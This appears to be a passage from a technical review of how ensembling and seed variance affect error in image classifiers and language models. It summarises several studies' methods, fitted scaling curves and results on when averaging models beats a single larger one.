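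The networks in each of these ensembles shared the same images and the same wrong labels. Giving each network its own set of wrong labels improved the results only slightly. This agrees with the rough split of ResNet18's variance above. Most of that variance came from the interaction between training set and seed, which averaging over seeds is enough to remove.

Rath-Manakidis and colleagues also tested their ensembles on three other collections of images with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. As they added networks, the loss on these collections fell linearly with the loss on CIFAR-10, so the benefit of averaging on CIFAR-10 was a good predictor of its benefit on less familiar images.

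### Networks that see each example once

A single wide network does better than an ensemble of narrow ones when the training data are always fresh. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained ResNets on CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million CIFAR-like images, and transformers on the text dataset Wikitext-103, using each example once. They also trained ResNets on ImageNet, altering the images heavily so that repeated ones looked new. With fresh data, the loss on each new batch is in effect a test loss, because the network has not seen those examples.

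Averaging narrow networks over seeds reduced the error, but the bias was much larger than the variance. Once networks were wide enough, neither averaging nor further widening made much difference. A width of 128 was enough for CIFAR-5m, while ImageNet required about 512 and Wikitext-103 about 4,000.

Vyas and colleagues use "bias" here to mean the gap between an ensemble and an infinitely wide network. This gap leaves out any error that the infinitely wide network also makes, so the bias in the usual sense is at least as large. The gap also includes any sampling variance, because the networks in an ensemble were trained on the same data in the same order.

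They traced the shared error of narrow networks to how fast networks learn different patterns. In a simplified model whose features stay fixed, narrow and wide networks had nearly the same range of learning speeds, but in narrow networks more of the correct answer depended on patterns the network learns slowly. This is true of every narrow network, whatever its seed, so averaging them doesn't remove the resulting error. The ResNets trained on CIFAR-5m showed a similar difference.

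When Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on 50,000 images with 50% label noise, the variance was much larger than with clean labels. The networks overfitted, and their test error went through epoch-wise double descent. Some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wider ones. *On the reversed bias-variance tradeoff in deep ensembles* describes a similar effect far into the overparameterised range, where an ensemble's test loss can rise as its members get larger or train for longer.

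This is possible even if bias falls with width, because a seed-only ensemble still has sampling variance. If that variance rises with width by more than the bias falls, wider members make a worse ensemble. Nobody has measured whether this is the cause here.

### Reducible loss in language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its loss is the cross-entropy of those predictions, measured in nats (the unit that comes from using natural logarithms). Some of this loss is unavoidable because text is not fully predictable. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q the model's prediction, the expected loss is

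L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Averaged over many texts, the first term is the irreducible loss and the second is the reducible loss, the part a better model could remove. Suppose the next word is "mat" 60% of the time and "sofa" 40% of the time. A perfect model has a loss of 0.673. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693, so its reducible loss is 0.020.

Reducible loss is the sum of bias and variance. It excludes the noise that single labels add to the bias of an image classifier, so dividing the variance by it would give a variance share unaffected by that noise. But nobody knows the irreducible loss of real text. Researchers have to estimate it, usually by fitting a curve to the losses of models of different sizes and extrapolating.

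### When text is scarce

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how best to use 200 million tokens of web text if computing power were unlimited. Enlarging the model or repeating the text eventually raised the loss on new text, and they estimate that this approach can reach a loss of about 3.75 nats at best.

Stronger regularisation removed the problem. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the number of epochs and the weight decay separately for models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The best weight decay was up to about 30 times the usual value, and the models read the text 8 or 16 times. The loss now fell steadily with size, following the curve

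loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Extending the curve suggests that even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

They then trained several models of 300 million parameters each, changing only the seed, and averaged their logits. One such model had a loss of 3.57. As the number of models K grew, the loss approached 3.34, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly as 1/K. That limit is lower than the 3.43 limit for a single model of unlimited size. The 1/K rule predicts a loss of 3.455 for two models and 3.417 for three, which agrees with the finding that three models already beat 3.43. By the fitted curve, one model with 600 million parameters would have a loss of about 3.5, so two models of half the size do better for the same total number of parameters.

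The ensemble did better with more epochs and less weight decay than were best for a single model. These settings made each model overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27. This makes sense if the extra overfitting is mostly variance, which averaging removes. Increasing both the size and the number of models gave an estimated limit of 3.17.

The size of each model still mattered. Averaging even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than a single model of unlimited size. As with the narrow networks of Vyas and colleagues, averaging cannot remove the errors that small models share.

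These limits come from extending curves fitted to four model sizes and small ensembles. Repeating the single-model fit with three seeds changed its limit by at most 0.02, much less than the differences between methods. The advantage also appears without extrapolation. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models achieved a loss that the ordinary approach would need an estimated 3.75 times as much text to reach.

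The results also show roughly how large the seed variance is. As the amount of text grows, the curves that Kim and colleagues fitted level off between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, which can serve as an estimate of the irreducible loss. A single model with a loss of 3.57 then has a reducible loss of 1.6 to 1.7. Averaging unlimited seeds would remove 0.23 of that, or about 14%, leaving bias and sampling variance.

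Averaging also helped an existing model. Kim and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 3.2, a three-billion-parameter model, on four billion tokens of mathematical text. Across three mathematics tests, one copy had a mean score of 35.8%, and eight copies combined had a mean score of 40.6%. A single model trained with standard settings on 73 billion tokens of the same kind of text had a mean score of 39.2%.

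### Why an ensemble can train for longer

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models of 11 to 680 million parameters repeatedly on the same text, using 10 to 100 million tokens. At 85 million parameters, the loss on new text reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached this minimum sooner.

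Their theory splits an ensemble's squared error as above, into the seed variance, which averaging divides by the number of models E, and a shared error, which averaging doesn't change. To see which part changes in training, they trained 20 models on 20 million tokens, with the examples either in the same order for every model or in a different order for each. In both cases, the ensemble's loss approached its limit roughly as 1/E. The seed variance hardly changed during the first 1,000 updates (between six and seven epochs), then grew about tenfold by epoch 40. It therefore contributes to late overfitting in language models, as it does in image classifiers trained on wrong labels, although here it grew without any deliberately added label noise.

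An ensemble suppresses this growth, so it can profit from longer training. Yang, Miao and Bordelon derive how much longer for a random-feature model with as many parameters as training examples and no label noise. In one case, the shared error at training time τ is a constant plus D/τ, while a single model's error grows as H√τ. For a large ensemble, the best stopping time minimises

D/τ + H√τ/E

Setting the derivative to zero gives τ^(3/2) = 2DE/H, so the best training time grows as E^(2/3). Four times as many models should therefore train about 2.5 times as long. For other kinds of target, the best time grows in proportion to E or stops growing.

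In the language models, the best number of epochs grew roughly as E^0.27, where E is the number of models in the ensemble, so an ensemble of four should train about 1.45 times as long as one model. The direction agrees with the theory, but there is no reason to expect the same exponent, because the language models learn their features and may not be near the interpolation threshold.

An average of four models also did better than one larger model with the same total number of parameters, by 0.12 to 0.20 nats. All these models were trained without weight decay, which probably exaggerates the advantage, since large single models benefited most from strong weight decay in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But the ensemble still did better in those experiments after careful tuning, so missing regularisation cannot explain the whole advantage.

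### When text is plentiful

Large language models normally train on far more tokens than they have parameters. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much error averaging removes from such models. They tested several public families (Pythia, DataDecide, Delphi and Qwen) on web text from August 2026, and also used character-level models they trained themselves.

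They define the spread as the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of the ensemble. Most of their ensembles are pairs, which remove only half of the variance, so they double the spread of a pair to estimate what averaging an unlimited number of models would remove. In most families the models differ only in their seeds. But each Qwen pair combines a model from one generation with a similar-sized one from the next, so its spread also reflects different training data and methods.

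Both the spread and the reducible loss left after averaging shrank as the models grew. Each was roughly proportional to N^(−x), where N is the number of parameters and x is the exponent below:

| Models | Exponent for the spread | Exponent for the remaining reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 |
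| Qwen | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Character-level | 0.082 | 0.170 |

In every family, the spread shrank more slowly than the reducible loss, so it made up a growing fraction of that loss. (Another caption in the paper gives 0.138 for Pythia's spread, which would strengthen the pattern.) The fraction grows gradually. For example, if the spread were 10% of the reducible loss in a small DataDecide model trained on Dolma, these exponents would make it about 12% in a model ten times as large.

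The fraction depends on the estimate of the irreducible loss, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put at 0.317 nats per byte, within a range from 0.260 to 0.334. For some values in that range, the fraction grows only slightly with model size. As a check, they estimated each model's reducible loss by comparing its predictions with those of a stronger reference model. The fraction again grew overall with size in all five groups they tested.

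Although averaging removes a growing fraction of the error, most of the ensembles still had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total parameters or training compute. The gap generally narrowed with size, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that the ensemble must eventually have the lower loss if the fitted curves continue to hold. But the predicted crossover size depends on a ratio of fitted constants raised to the power 1/(α − γ), where α is the exponent for the loss of a single model and γ the exponent for the spread. If α − γ is 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, so a 10% error in the ratio changes the predicted size by a factor of 2.6.

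The advantage of ensembles in the experiments of Kim and colleagues therefore seems to depend on scarce text. The studies cover very different amounts of text per parameter:

| Study | Training text | Parameters compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens, usually read 8 to 16 times | 0.75 to 7 parameters per token |
| Yang, Miao and Bordelon | 10 to 100 million tokens, usually read about 40 times or more | About 0.1 to 8.5 parameters per token |
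| Vyas and colleagues, Wikitext-103 | Each token seen once | Not overparameterised in practice, since the text never repeats |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, character-level | 25 to 200 bytes per parameter | Far less than one parameter per byte |

Kim and colleagues call their largest models overparameterised, and the models in the first two rows do overfit. But a model can overfit by memorising only some of its text, so overfitting doesn't show that it could fit all of it. By the rule of thumb for image classifiers, fitting 100 million tokens with a vocabulary of about 50,000 would take five trillion parameters, far more than any of these models has. That rule may be much too strict for text, so the largest models could still be able to fit the smaller datasets. The public models in the last study train on much more text than they could memorise, and such training usually uses new text rather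 than repeating the same text.

Training an ensemble takes less compute if its models share part of their training, but the ensemble is then less useful. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained one character-level model partway, then trained several copies of it on the remaining text in different orders. Branching halfway through training lost about 63% of the spread between fully separate models. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that small changes matter most at the very start of training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried rewarding models for disagreeing, which increased the spread but made the individual models worse, so the ensemble barely improved.

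### Repeated answers from one model

*The Hot Mess of AI* also splits error into bias and variance, but by asking one trained model the same question many times, usually at least 30, instead of retraining it. The answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random and, in some tests, because the examples in the prompt change. The variance share, which the paper calls error-incoherence, rose as models reasoned for longer. Averaging the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions made the variance fall in proportion to one over the number of answers, much as in the formula for K networks. But every answer came from the same trained parameters, so any mistake that depends on the training data or the seed is repeated in all of them and counts as bias here, even if retraining would remove it.

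Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that this variance share is inflated when each answer is one-hot, with a probability of 1 for one option and 0 for the others. The geometric mean of such answers puts nearly all its weight on the most common one, so if that option is right, all the error counts as variance. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets a share of 1.000, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125. On the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test, four other measures of inconsistency were lower for the largest models than for the smallest in three model families. The objection applies to the tests with one-hot answers, not to the main tests of frontier models, which used probabilities for each option. Even a perfect measure of this kind would not directly show how much retraining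 changes a model's answers, because two retrained copies could each give the same answer every time and still disagree with each other on every question.
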